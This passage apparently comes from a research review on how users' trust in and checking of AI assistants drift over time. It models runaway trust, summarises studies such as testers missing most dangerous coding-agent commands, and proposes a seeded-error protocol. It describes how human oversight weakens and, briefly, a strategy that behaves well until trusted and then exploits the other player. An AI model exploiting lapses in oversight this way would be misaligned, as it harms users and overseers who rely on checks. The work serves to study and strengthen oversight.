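The first part is the upward pull of apparent successes, which include every missed error, and the second is the correction. The table compares them for ed = 0.1 and k = 15, where k = 15 means that a noticed error weighs 15 times as much as an apparent success. The table gives the upward pull for bc = 0, but it is almost the same for bc = 0.5.

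| Trust | Upward pull | Correction if bc = 0 | Correction if bc = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

If tone makes no difference, trust rises when it is below 0.64 and falls when it is above, so it settles at 0.64. If confident wording halves the user's checking, the correction is always too weak, and trust climbs to 1.

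To find the general rule, write a for ed(1 − bc). The average change is then proportional to

(1 − T) × [1 − a − (k − 1)aT].

This is zero at T = 1, where the user checks nothing and so has nothing to correct her. It is also zero when the bracket is zero, at T = (1 − a)/((k − 1)a). Close to full trust, the bracket is about 1 − ka. If that is positive, trust just below 1 keeps rising. Full trust is therefore stable when

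k × e × d × (1 − bc) < 1.

In the example, the left side is 1.5 when bc = 0 and 0.75 when bc = 0.5. The assistant's confidence is constant in both cases, so trust can run away through the smaller loop that Lee and See described, without the fourth premise.

### Better assistants and runaway trust

A more accurate assistant makes the left side of that condition smaller, which makes runaway trust more likely. Suppose checks always work, tone makes no difference and k = 15. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, the user notices enough errors to hold trust at 0.64. At a 5% error rate, the user notices too few errors to stop trust from rising and ends up checking nothing.

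The chance that a check catches an error may also fall as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of human review in high-risk fields, cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the error rate halves and d drops from 1 to 0.8, the user's checks find 60% fewer errors rather than 50% fewer. Her skill may decline too. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that an assistant's reliability affects what people learn through the checks it prompts, so people may learn less about judging for themselves from an assistant that is always right.

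Runaway trust isn't always harmful. In the same example, with perfect checks, the user misses 5.7 errors per hundred answers if the assistant is wrong 20% of the time, 6.4 if it is wrong 10% of the time, and 5 if it is wrong 5% of the time. Halving the error rate from 20% to 10% doesn't reduce the errors she misses, because she checks less. Once she has stopped checking, every further improvement in the assistant does reduce them.

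A perfectly rational worker would show almost the same pattern. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculated how long someone should spend checking each AI draft when an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to fix, and 600 to deal with if missed. A worker who knows the AI's error rate misses errors in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI makes errors in 2% or 30% of them. As the AI improves, the worker saves time, but the work gets no more accurate until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile. A steady rate of missed errors therefore does not prove runaway trust.

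In the trust model with perfect checks and no effect of tone, the user eventually stops checking if the error rate is below 1/k, where k is the weight she gives a noticed error relative to a success. By the break-even rule, she should stop only if the error rate is below the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed error. The two thresholds are equal only if k equals the cost of a missed error divided by the cost of a check, which is 80 for the legal researcher. If her k is only 15, she will eventually stop checking any assistant with an error rate below 6.7%, although checking is worthwhile down to 1.25%.

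Trusting the AI too much also wastes more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it really does saves about 12 minutes per task but misses more errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. (This holds if the AI makes errors in more than 8.5% of drafts.) A worker who thinks it makes ten times as many errors as it does loses only 7 minutes. Lijo tested part of this on a language model reviewing another model's drafts. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may respond less sharply to a wrong error rate than the model did.

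Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar asymmetry in a model of workers dividing their effort among projects. If workers overestimate the AI, a more capable AI can lower their total output over some range, because they cut their own effort too much. If they underestimate it, improvements still help, but less.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if an employer pays people based only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of sustaining human effort, such as checking the AI's output, grows without limit as the AI improves. This happens because a careful worker's results differ less and less from a careless one's.

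Requiring some random checks works better in the trust model. Suppose the user in the runaway case (k = 15, bc = 0.5) must check a random 10% of answers however much she trusts the assistant, and checks the rest as before. Her trust settles near 0.76 instead of climbing to 1. She checks about 21% of answers in total, because the errors she finds in the required checks keep her cautious enough to check some of the others. In this model, any fixed rate of checks that catch errors, however low, prevents complete trust. The benefit shrinks if people check carelessly, like the operators who opened the right readings without taking them in.

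### Confidence that rises with trust

So far the assistant's confidence has been constant, and trust has had a single level that it moves towards from any starting point below 1. To add the fourth premise, let confidence rise with trust so that bc = 0.7T, and let k = 30. The arithmetic is the same whichever route leads from trust to confidence. Apart from T = 1, trust is then steady where

0.1 × (1 − 0.7T)(1 + 29T) = 1,

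which has solutions near 0.49 and 0.90. Trust that starts below 0.90 settles near 0.49, and trust that starts above it rises to 1. Two people with the same assistant and the same work could therefore end up in very different places. If reliance on chatbots starts high, as it did in the experiments with deceptive advisers, some users may begin above the dividing line.

The fourth premise causes this split. If confidence stayed fixed at its value for a trust of 0.49, everyone would return to 0.49. With 0.6 in place of 0.7, full trust is no longer stable and everyone settles near 0.43. With 0.8, everyone ends up at full trust. For these values of k and ed, the split occurs only if this number is between about 0.67 and 0.76. Since the evidence for the fourth premise is the weakest of the four, there is little reason to expect real users to divide neatly into two groups.

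The equation also describes only average changes, but luck can matter as much as history. Suppose each apparent success moves trust 1% of the way to 1, so a noticed error removes 30% of it. A user whose trust is 0.49 then has about a one in eight chance of climbing past 0.90 before she notices another error. At 0.90, she has about a 70% chance of never noticing another. If she does, her trust falls well below the dividing line. If each step were a tenth as large, luck would mostly even out and the averages would be a good guide.

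### Do unchecked answers count as successes?

The model assumes that an unchecked answer raises trust as much as one the user has checked and found correct. Suppose instead that it counts only w times as much, where w is between 0 and 1. Close to full trust, almost every answer is unchecked, so the condition for full trust to be stable becomes

k × e × d × (1 − bc) < w.

In the runaway case, the left side was 0.75, so full trust would no longer be stable if an unchecked answer counted less than three-quarters as much as a confirmed one. If unchecked answers counted for nothing, trust would settle at 0.375 however rarely the user checked, but it would take longer to get there with less checking.

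The value of w may matter more than any other in the model. The experiments with deceptive advisers suggest it is small, since agreement didn't clearly grow without feedback. But if w is zero, the model can't explain why trust would return to a high starting level after checking stops, which was the alternative account of the legal researcher's drift. Explaining that return would need an extra term that pulls trust back towards the user's first impression.

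Users who don't learn from unchecked answers may also never discover that an assistant is good. Qi and Wang cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't explore enough.

### Colleagues who stop checking

The legal researcher may also check less because her colleagues check less. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who repeatedly choose between solving a task alone, accepting the AI's answer unchecked, and verifying it. Each person keeps an estimate of the AI's quality. Verifying an answer shows them the truth and changes the estimate most. Biswas assumes that an unchecked answer also changes the estimate, but by less, and makes the AI look better than it is.

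People in the simulation also see what their neighbours do. The appeal of accepting an answer unchecked rises by s × (the share of neighbours who did so in the last round), where s is the strength of this social proof. This can reduce checking even if nobody's trust in the AI changes, because skipping checks seems normal.

Biswas first analysed a simpler version in which people are either careful or not. If u is the share who accept answers unchecked, it is steady when

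u = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(su − g))),

where g is the advantage of being careful and θ is how reliably people choose the better option. As a function of u, the right side is an S-shaped curve with a maximum slope of θs/4. It can cross the line for u three times only if that slope exceeds 1, so tipping requires θs > 4. Two of the crossings are then stable and the one between them is the tipping point.

The advantage of being careful must also lie between the two values of su − (1/θ) ln(u/(1 − u)) at u = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4/(θs))). With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, the highest setting in the main simulations, that range is about 0.26 to 0.34. At 0.30, the middle of the range, an office could settle with either 7% or 93% of people accepting answers unchecked, depending on how many did so at the start.

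In the full simulation, the share of verified answers fell smoothly from 29% to 0.2% as social proof rose from 0 to 0.6, with no such jump. Populations that started with high trust reached the same outcome as those that started with low trust, even when θ was 30. Biswas attributes this to differences between people, chance, and the way the advantage of checking keeps changing as people learn. A real office might likewise stop checking gradually, which is harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

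Biswas then tested three interventions with a poor AI, hard tasks and social proof set to 0.3. In the table, overreliance is the average score lost by accepting answers unchecked, with 1 point lost for a wrong answer and half a point for a partly correct one. Regret is how much worse people's choices were than the best available ones.

| Condition | Answers verified | Overreliance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
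| No intervention | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| People see others verifying | 100% | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Social proof cut to 60% | 17% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Cost of checking cut by three-quarters | 12% | – | 0.24 |

Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checks easier. But the interventions differed greatly in strength. Seeing everyone else verify could add up to 1.0 to the appeal of verifying, more than three times the 0.3 that social proof could add to the appeal of skipping it. Making checks easier reduced the burden of verifying by only about 0.11 on a typical hard task. Cutting social proof to 60% reduced the appeal of skipping by at most 0.12. These two changes were similar in size and had fairly similar effects on how often people verified. Regret probably rose when checks became easier because the best choice improved and most people still didn't make it.

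The structure of the network had little effect on overreliance. Without social proof, overreliance was 0.30 or 0.31, whether the network was random or had a few highly connected people at its centre. With social proof, it rose to about 0.51 in both networks. Influential people made a difference mainly when they passed on their opinions of the AI as well as their experience with it. When the best-connected people started out sceptical, overreliance fell from 0.30 to 0.27.

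### Developers who respond to trust

In both models the assistant's quality is fixed, but developers might spend less on safety if nobody checks. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trust or Check?* using evolutionary game theory. Users and developers play repeated rounds, and successful strategies spread because others copy them. Developers provide either safe AI, which costs them more, or unsafe AI, which may lead to punishment.

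In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Bashir and colleagues follow Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) in defining trust as reduced monitoring. This makes trust a behavior, unlike the attitude T in the illustrative model. A trusting user checks every round until the developer has been safe three times in a row, then checks each later round with a 25% probability. If the first three rounds are safe, this averages 4.75 checks over ten rounds. Other users always adopt the AI without checking, never adopt it, or check every time. A fifth group stops using the AI after repeatedly finding it unsafe, and then checks less often.

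A few users who check whether the AI is safe can protect everyone, because they make unsafe AI less profitable. In one set of simulations, the developer gains 4 points per round from a user who adopts its AI, but loses 0.5 if the AI is safe and only 0.1, as punishment, if it is unsafe. If no user checks, unsafe AI earns 3.9 points per round and safe AI earns 3.5. But a user who checks abandons unsafe AI after one round, so over ten rounds the developer earns an average of only 0.39 points per round from that user. If everyone adopts the AI at first, safe AI is more profitable as long as more than about 11% of users check.

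Each user would still rather leave the checking to someone else. When the monitoring cost was low, enough users stayed vigilant to keep developers building safe AI. At a cost of 0.5 per check, an eighth of a user's benefit from safe AI, the population cycled. Users stopped checking because the AI was safe, developers cut safety because users had stopped checking, and vigilant users then became more common again. At a cost of 1, users gave up monitoring, developers turned to unsafe AI, and most users eventually stopped using it.

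The mathematical analysis found three simple outcomes that can last:

- Nobody uses AI and developers offer only unsafe systems. This is stable if unsafe AI does users more harm than good.
- Everyone uses unsafe AI. This is stable if unsafe AI is still better for users than none and the punishment is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everyone uses safe AI. This is stable if the punishment is larger than the cost of safety.

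If unsafe AI is harmful and the punishment is large, the outcomes with no AI and with safe AI are both stable, and the starting point determines which one a population reaches. Trusting strategies also affect which outcome is reached, but they don't change which of the three are possible.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn by trial and error instead of copying others. When these users and developers tried a random strategy 1% of the time, safety collapsed at a monitoring cost of 2, half of the user's benefit. At 10%, 56% of developers still provided safe AI at that cost. More frequent random choices have an effect like that of required random checks, since some users keep monitoring even when it isn't worthwhile.

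The correction in this model partly depends on harm being visible. Users who never check still receive lower payoffs from harmful AI, and they can copy people who do better. In legal research, where missed errors may never come to light, people may not learn which strategy was better. If harm stays hidden, less monitoring could lead to worse AI without users ever becoming vigilant again.

Developers in the model also choose between safe and unsafe AI at the start, so they can't provide safe AI at first and then cut corners once users relax. Perret and colleagues included a strategy that behaves well until the other player reaches their trust threshold and then exploits them. A user who checks a quarter of the time would take four rounds on average to notice the change. Something similar could happen without bad intent if a company updated a reliable assistant and the new version was worse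 at one kind of task.

### Which numbers anyone has measured

The best measurements concern k, the weight of a noticed error. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people do 40 trials of picking which of two pictures they had seen before. After each pick, an automated aid recommended one of the pictures. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then made a final choice and learned whether it was correct, and so whether the aid had been right, before rating their trust in the aid out of 100. Trust rose by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points when the aid was right and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 when it was wrong.

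A failure therefore moved trust about three times as far as a success, but k in the model is probably smaller than 3. A person whose trust is 70 has 70 points to lose and only 30 to gain, so even with k = 1 a failure would move them more than twice as far as a success. At that level, a ratio of 3 corresponds to a k of about 1.3. The final trust ratings averaged 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, which would imply a similar k, between 1.4 and 2.0, if trust had settled by then. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gave failures 1.5 times the weight of successes, a value taken from a meta-analysis. When its robots were 90% reliable, the total trust lost was only 13% of the total gained.

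These values are far below the 15 and 30 in the worked cases. With k = 2, trust would run away for any assistant that was right more than half the time, even with perfect checks and no effect of tone. Many people keep checking assistants that are usually right, so some assumption in the model must be too pessimistic. Unchecked answers may count for much less than confirmed ones, or people may check for reasons unrelated to trust. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, for example, 39% said high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. Errors may also weigh more in real work than in a picture game.

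How much an error lowers trust seems to depend on its consequences and on how confident the assistant sounded. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led people to abandon a correct answer, but by 3.7 when they kept their answer. Errors that users catch in time may therefore do less to correct their trust than errors that cause harm. In the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, 30% of the AI's answers in the control group were wrong, but the AI gave those answers with low confidence and people's bets still rose. Bets did not rise after a run of confident errors. If confident errors weigh more, an assistant that sounds surer discourages checking but also makes each error that users discover lower their trust more. In the runaway case, where confident wording halved checking, doubling k would exactly cancel the effect of that wording.

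There is much less evidence about b. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* logged whether 192 people opened links or searched the web before accepting an AI's answers to hard medical questions. Showing the model's uncertainty about each step of its argument reduced the share of answers for which people opened a link from 56% to 32%, and the share for which they searched from 34% to 25%. A single score for the whole answer had no significant effect on either. The drop in link use is about what bc = 0.43 would produce, but it came from showing doubt rather than from sounding surer. The display may have made people feel that the answer had already been checked. A single number for confidence therefore can't represent how an answer's presentation affects how much people check it.

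Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) directly measures how often people both check an action and notice that it is dangerous. In a study of the company's coding agent, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected its actions, and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. They caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the model's terms, the product d(1 − bc)(1 − T) fell by about 70%. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a tester who caught 5% of them would notice one for every 2,000 requests. The figures don't show whether the testers had come to trust the agent more or had stopped reading the prompts.

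## How to measure changes in trust and scrutiny over sessions

A decline in checking over months is harder to explain than one within a single session, like that of Anthropic's testers, because the assistant, the work and the user can all change between sessions. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions measure effects right after a single session, so they can't show whether those effects last. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that researchers had rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

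### What to record in each session

To recognise drift, a team first needs to know the assistant's accuracy in each session. An expert could check a random sample of answers without seeing what the user did with them. If 90 of 100 sampled answers are right, the true accuracy is probably within about 6 percentage points of 90%.

The team also needs to ask the user how much she trusts the model. Her answer is easy to collect but is a poor substitute for watching what she does. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, how much people said they relied on the AI explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its recommendations. A question with a right answer, such as "How many of the next 100 answers do you expect to be correct?", helps because the team can compare her reply with the expert's figure.

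The team should record separately how often the user accepts correct output and how often she accepts wrong output. It should also record how often and how thoroughly she checks it, for example which sources she opened and for how long. Some operators of the simulated life-support system opened the right readings without taking them in, so it should occasionally ask her what a source said. The team should record how confident each answer sounded and calculate calibration separately for each session, much as Zhang, Li and colleagues did for each turn of a conversation. This would show whether the assistant has stopped hedging.

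In a chat, it may be unclear what counts as accepting an answer. Pyae notes that chatbot users rephrase their questions and combine parts of several replies, whereas participants in most reliance experiments accept or reject one recommendation. A team can instead count the individual factual claims that end up in the finished work. But as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, overreliance is harder to detect when someone asks for life advice or an ethical judgment, because there is no clear standard for a correct answer.

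### Fewer missed errors from a less careful user

Suppose a user reviews 100 answers in each session. In session 1 the model is 80% accurate, so 20 answers are wrong. She rejects 60% of those and misses 8. By session 10 the model is 90% accurate, and she rejects only 30% of the 10 wrong answers, so she misses 7.

A manager who counts the errors in her finished work would see a slight improvement. But she now detects errors at half her old rate. At the old rate, she would have missed only 4. Her impression of the model would be even more misleading. She noticed 12 errors in session 1 and 3 in session 10, so the model seems to make a quarter as many errors as before, when it actually makes half as many.

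If a missed error wastes 60 minutes and a check takes 2 minutes, the break-even error rate is 3.3%, as before, so the improvement gave her no reason to stop checking. If a check takes 8 minutes instead, the break-even rate is 13.3%, and she would be right to check everything in session 1 and nothing in session 10.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for tasks in which people answer alone, see the AI's answer and then make a final decision:

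relative AI reliance = (cases where the user was wrong, the AI was right and the user switched to its answer) / (all cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (cases where the user was right, the AI was wrong and the user kept her answer) / (all cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong)

Suppose a user starts out wrong on 20 questions that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on 12 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 60%. If she starts out right on 10 questions that the AI gets wrong, and keeps her answer on 7, her relative self-reliance is 70%. If relative AI reliance falls, she is rejecting more good advice, and if relative self-reliance falls, she is giving up more of her right answers for wrong ones, which is overreliance. If she simply comes to trust the AI more, we would expect relative AI reliance to rise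 and relative self-reliance to fall.

Both measures leave out cases where the user and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or reached the same answer independently. A simpler measure, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction, is the share of all decisions that match the system's. This fraction can rise just because the user and the system both get better at the task.

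Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on about 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance barely changed (72% and 69%). Average trust was 4.4 or 4.5 out of 7 with or without the highlighting, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the change.

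In a long collaboration, relative self-reliance may not show that a user's skills are fading, because it counts only the questions she can still answer alone. If she gets only five of those ten questions right at first but still keeps 70% of her correct answers, her score stays the same while she catches half as many errors. The team should therefore also track how accurate her first answers are. Making people answer first may also make them think harder than usual, so it is best done on only a small sample of tasks.

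### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates how well a user can tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily she accepts answers in general. Let H be the share of correct answers she accepts and F the share of wrong answers she accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

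bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A sensitivity of 0 means she accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. A negative bias means she leans towards accepting answers, and a positive bias means she leans towards rejecting them.

In the ten-session example, the user accepted 40% of wrong answers at first and 70% later. To calculate her sensitivity and bias, we also need to know what share of the correct answers she accepted. In the table, we assume 90% for session 1 and give two possibilities for session 10.

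| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 90% | 40% | 80% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Session 10, if she accepts more readily | 98% | 70% | 95% | 1.53 | −1.29 |
| Session 10, if she can't tell them apart | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | −0.52 |

In the last row she rejects 30% of answers, whether right or wrong, as if at random. She may be skimming, or the model's remaining errors may be harder to spot. Her acceptance rate has fallen from 80% to 70%, which on its own would suggest that she had become more sceptical.

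In the middle row, she can tell right from wrong as well as before but needs less convincing to accept an answer. Rising trust would have this effect, and some of it is justified. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a formula in which the evidence someone should require before rejecting an answer is proportional to the odds that it is right. When accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, those odds go from 4:1 to 9:1, so she should require 2.25 times as much evidence. If her bias in session 1 suited the stakes, the best bias in session 10 would be

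−0.51 − ln(2.25)/1.53 = −1.04.

With this bias, she would reject 39% of wrong answers. So if she has only become readier to accept answers, about two-thirds of the fall from 60% to 30% is a justified response to the better model. If she can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, the better model doesn't justify the fall unless lighter checking saves her more time than she loses to the extra errors.

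*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people, they took its advice 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. That gives a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a bias of about +0.6, so people were poor judges of the advice and leaned towards rejecting it. Since the AI was right 77% of the time overall, Berger and colleagues conclude that people relied on it too little. Reliance on chatbots often starts much higher, so a team shouldn't assume that its users lean towards either accepting or rejecting advice.

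The rate of appropriate reliance, meaning how often people follow right advice or override wrong advice, can rise even if people become no better at telling the two apart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised this rate by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the explanations' effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. People may have accepted more advice, right or wrong, which raises the rate when most of the advice is right.

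### Seeded errors

To measure whether people catch a model's errors, a team needs answers it knows are wrong. To find 42 natural errors, an expert has to check about 420 answers if the model is 90% accurate, and about 4,200 if it is 99% accurate. The team can avoid most of this effort by placing errors in the work on purpose, called seeded errors. Anthropic's study used the same idea, but it gave each tester only one dangerous command, so it couldn't measure how any one person changed.

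To detect a fall in the rejection rate from p to q, with 5% significance and 80% power, the number of seeded errors needed in each period is about

[1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

where m is the average of p and q. (80% power means an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size.) For a fall from 60% to 30%, this gives 42 in each period. A fall from 60% to 50% would take about 388, so small teams can detect only large changes.

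Even 42 seeded errors are a lot for one person. If the team put them all into 100 answers from the 90% accurate model, over half of the answers would be wrong and the user would soon notice. At five per session, the test would take nine sessions, and her behaviour might change in the meantime. Five would still raise the error rate she sees from 10% to 15%, which could make her more careful than usual. Someone also has to remove the errors she misses before the work goes out. If each seeded error takes ten minutes to prepare and clean up, the 84 needed for both periods take 14 hours.

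The seeded errors should also resemble the model's own mistakes. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a workplace test of AI skills, first instructed a model to state falsehoods, but it refused and sometimes revealed the test by explaining why. They now use code to insert errors after the model replies, and choose types common in machine-written summaries, such as claims the source doesn't support.

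They also place true but surprising statements next to the errors and count how often people wrongly change them, because someone who doubted everything would score well on a test that counted only caught errors. When each person sees only a few errors, someone may catch all of them, and the sensitivity formula would then give an infinite value. Peh and colleagues therefore add half an error to the number caught and one to the total, so that five out of five counts as 5.5/6, or 92%.

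Another problem is that the AI may find the errors for the user. When Peh and colleagues gave their model the source text and a draft containing errors, it corrected every error in every run. Checking this way is legitimate if users are free to do it at work, but the result then measures the user and the model together.

### When the work, the model or the users change

A user's detection rate can fall because the errors get harder to spot. Suppose she catches 80% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. If two-thirds of the errors are obvious in session 1 and one-sixth in session 10, her overall detection rate falls from 60% to 30%, although she still catches each kind at the same rate. Better models may well produce this shift by making fewer obvious mistakes. To rule it out, a team can write all its seeded errors in advance, rate their difficulty and assign them to sessions at random.

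Users may also bring harder tasks to an assistant over time. In the three-wave study *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants' use of AI on difficult problems rose from 50% to 74%, while their confidence in verifying the results fell from 86% to 68%. A single average across easy and difficult problems could hide this combination.

If the developer updates the model, the team needs a new estimate of its accuracy, because the old figures may no longer apply. If the team can control when people receive the update, it can give a random half of them the new version first and compare the two groups. Even a small change in the task can also affect the model's performance. When Peh and colleagues added six facts to the materials for one of their test questions, the share of the model's replies with a particular fault fell from nine in ten to four in ten.

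People who stop using the assistant can also distort the average. Suppose five users rate their trust at 6 out of 7 and five rate it at 3, for an average of 4.5. If four of the users who gave a 3 quit, the average rises to 5.5 although no one's rating has changed. The team should compare each person's results with their own earlier ones, and ask those who leave for a final rating and their reason for leaving.

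Comparing people's trust ratings with their own earlier ratings can still mislead. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people writing with a language model, participants whose trust ratings rose started at an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale, while those whose ratings stayed stable started at 6.0. The second group had little room to rise, so their trust may have grown without their ratings showing it. Some of the first group's increase may also have been chance, because people who give an unusually low rating once tend to give a more typical one next time.

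### What newer methods add

Seeded errors are impractical to use all the time, so researchers have looked for signs of overreliance in ordinary computer activity. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information, and they measured overreliance by how much of it influenced people's final work. They then used software to group similar 10- to 60-second stretches of activity and looked for groups with especially high or low overreliance.

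In the trip planning task, people with high overreliance pasted five or six long passages a minute without editing them. People with low overreliance pasted one to three, often revised them, and tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot. When ranking equipment, they read the chatbot's reply and then worked through the list alone, while people with high overreliance went back to the reply for each item.

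Some people with high overreliance paused, seemed to doubt the chatbot and asked it follow-up questions, but still accepted its answer. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me". Counting every follow-up question as scrutiny would have made these people look careful despite their overreliance.

The patterns are correlations from sessions of about an hour and a half. Each task had a 15-minute limit, so people may have pasted quickly to save time. Liu and colleagues say they had too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. Over months, a user may also paste faster because she knows the software better. A team could use these patterns to decide when to insert seeded errors, but not as a substitute for them.

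Trust ratings also need careful interpretation, because people often don't change them. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with AI advice. After each decision, people learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. The paper compared the changes in these ratings with the changes expected under Bayes' rule. For example, if someone expects 70% accuracy and gives that expectation the weight of ten past answers, one wrong answer should lower it to 7/11, or 64%.

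67% of the ratings didn't change. Those that did changed by close to the full amount implied by Bayes' rule, with a slope of 0.95. Across all ratings, the slope was 0.49, which makes people look like slow learners because it includes the ratings that stayed the same. Ratings were also more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected.

Selecting only the ratings that changed leaves out the weakest reactions, so this doesn't prove that people learn almost perfectly when they learn at all. An unchanged rating could mean that someone's belief didn't change, or that it changed too little for them to move the slider. A team should report how many ratings changed separately from how much they changed. If a user's rating stays the same after an error is caught, her later checking may show whether the error affected her.

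Researchers have also tried to predict excessive trust. Kaneko and Yamada (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*, predicted whether people in a drone simulator would overestimate the AI at the next step. Their model was right 90% of the time. It gave no false warnings but missed 28% of the cases in which people overestimated the AI. It predicts only one step ahead within a short task, and it uses the AI's true performance, which users at work rarely know.

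In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) predicted trust over a longer period. In five sessions with two days between them, 53 people looked for soldiers in 30 images with an AI's help. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 four times per session and received feedback the next day. The researchers' Feedback-based Dynamic Trust Model, a decision tree, explained about 70% of the variation in the ratings, with a typical error of 0.65 points.

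Most of this accuracy came from knowing who the person was. A slightly larger version of the model explained 52% of the variation without the person's initial trust rating and 61% without their participant number. Removing any other variable lowered the explained variation by about two percentage points at most. The model may therefore do much worse with new users. Fer and colleagues also left out the first session because its ratings varied so much, although that is when people are forming their first impressions. The model predicts people's reported trust, so it wouldn't detect a user who gives the same rating every week while checking less and less.

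### A minimal protocol

The following plan would suit a team of twelve people who each review at least 100 AI answers every two weeks. It compares weeks 1–2 with weeks 9–10 and repeats the measurements in weeks 13–14 to see whether any change lasts.

1. Before starting, estimate how long a check takes and what a missed error costs, and calculate the break-even error rate. Record the model version for every answer. Tell the team that some answers will contain deliberate errors, but not when.
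2. At the start of each week, ask everyone how many of the next 100 answers they expect to be correct.
3. For each answer, log whether the person accepted, edited or rejected it, which sources they opened and for how long, and whether the answer was hedged.
4. In each measurement period, have code insert four errors and four true but surprising statements into each person's answers. Draw both at random from a list of items with rated difficulty. This gives 48 seeded errors per period, enough to detect a fall from 60% to 30% in the group but not in any one person. Remove all the errors before the work goes out.
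5. Have an expert check 100 random answers without seeded errors in each period, including ones that people rejected.
6. Ask each person to answer 20 questions before seeing the AI's answer. If they disagree with it as often as people did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, this gives about 50 cases for relative AI reliance and 30 for relative self-reliance.
7. Compare each person with their own results from weeks 1–2, and report separately on anyone who left.
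8. Treat a fall in detection as drift if it appears in both later periods, on seeded errors of similar difficulty, and the model's measured accuracy doesn't justify it. If people also expect more correct answers and their bias has fallen, trust is a likely cause. If their expectations haven't changed but their checks have become shorter, habituation or a heavier workload is more likely.
9. When the developer next updates the model, announce the update to a random half of the team a week before the other half. If trust was the reason people checked less, those who know about the update should start checking more.

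## What records of repeated use show

Companies and researchers have recorded how people use AI over periods ranging from a single session to about three years. None of these records measures all four links of the loop. Most count how often people approved, interrupted or followed an AI. Only a few include people's opinions of the AI, and none tracks whether a model sounded more confident as its users came to trust it. The records can show whether behaviour changed in the direction the loop predicts, but every such change has other possible explanations.

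### Dangerous commands within one session

In Anthropic's tester experiment, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission requests. Nothing dangerous ran, because the experimenters had changed only the text of one request.

The fall could come from habituation, tiredness or growing trust, since 50 harmless requests in a row are some evidence that the next one is harmless too. But these can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, before they had much time to get bored or build up trust. Similarly, people in the experiments with deceptive advisers relied heavily on the model from the first conversation.

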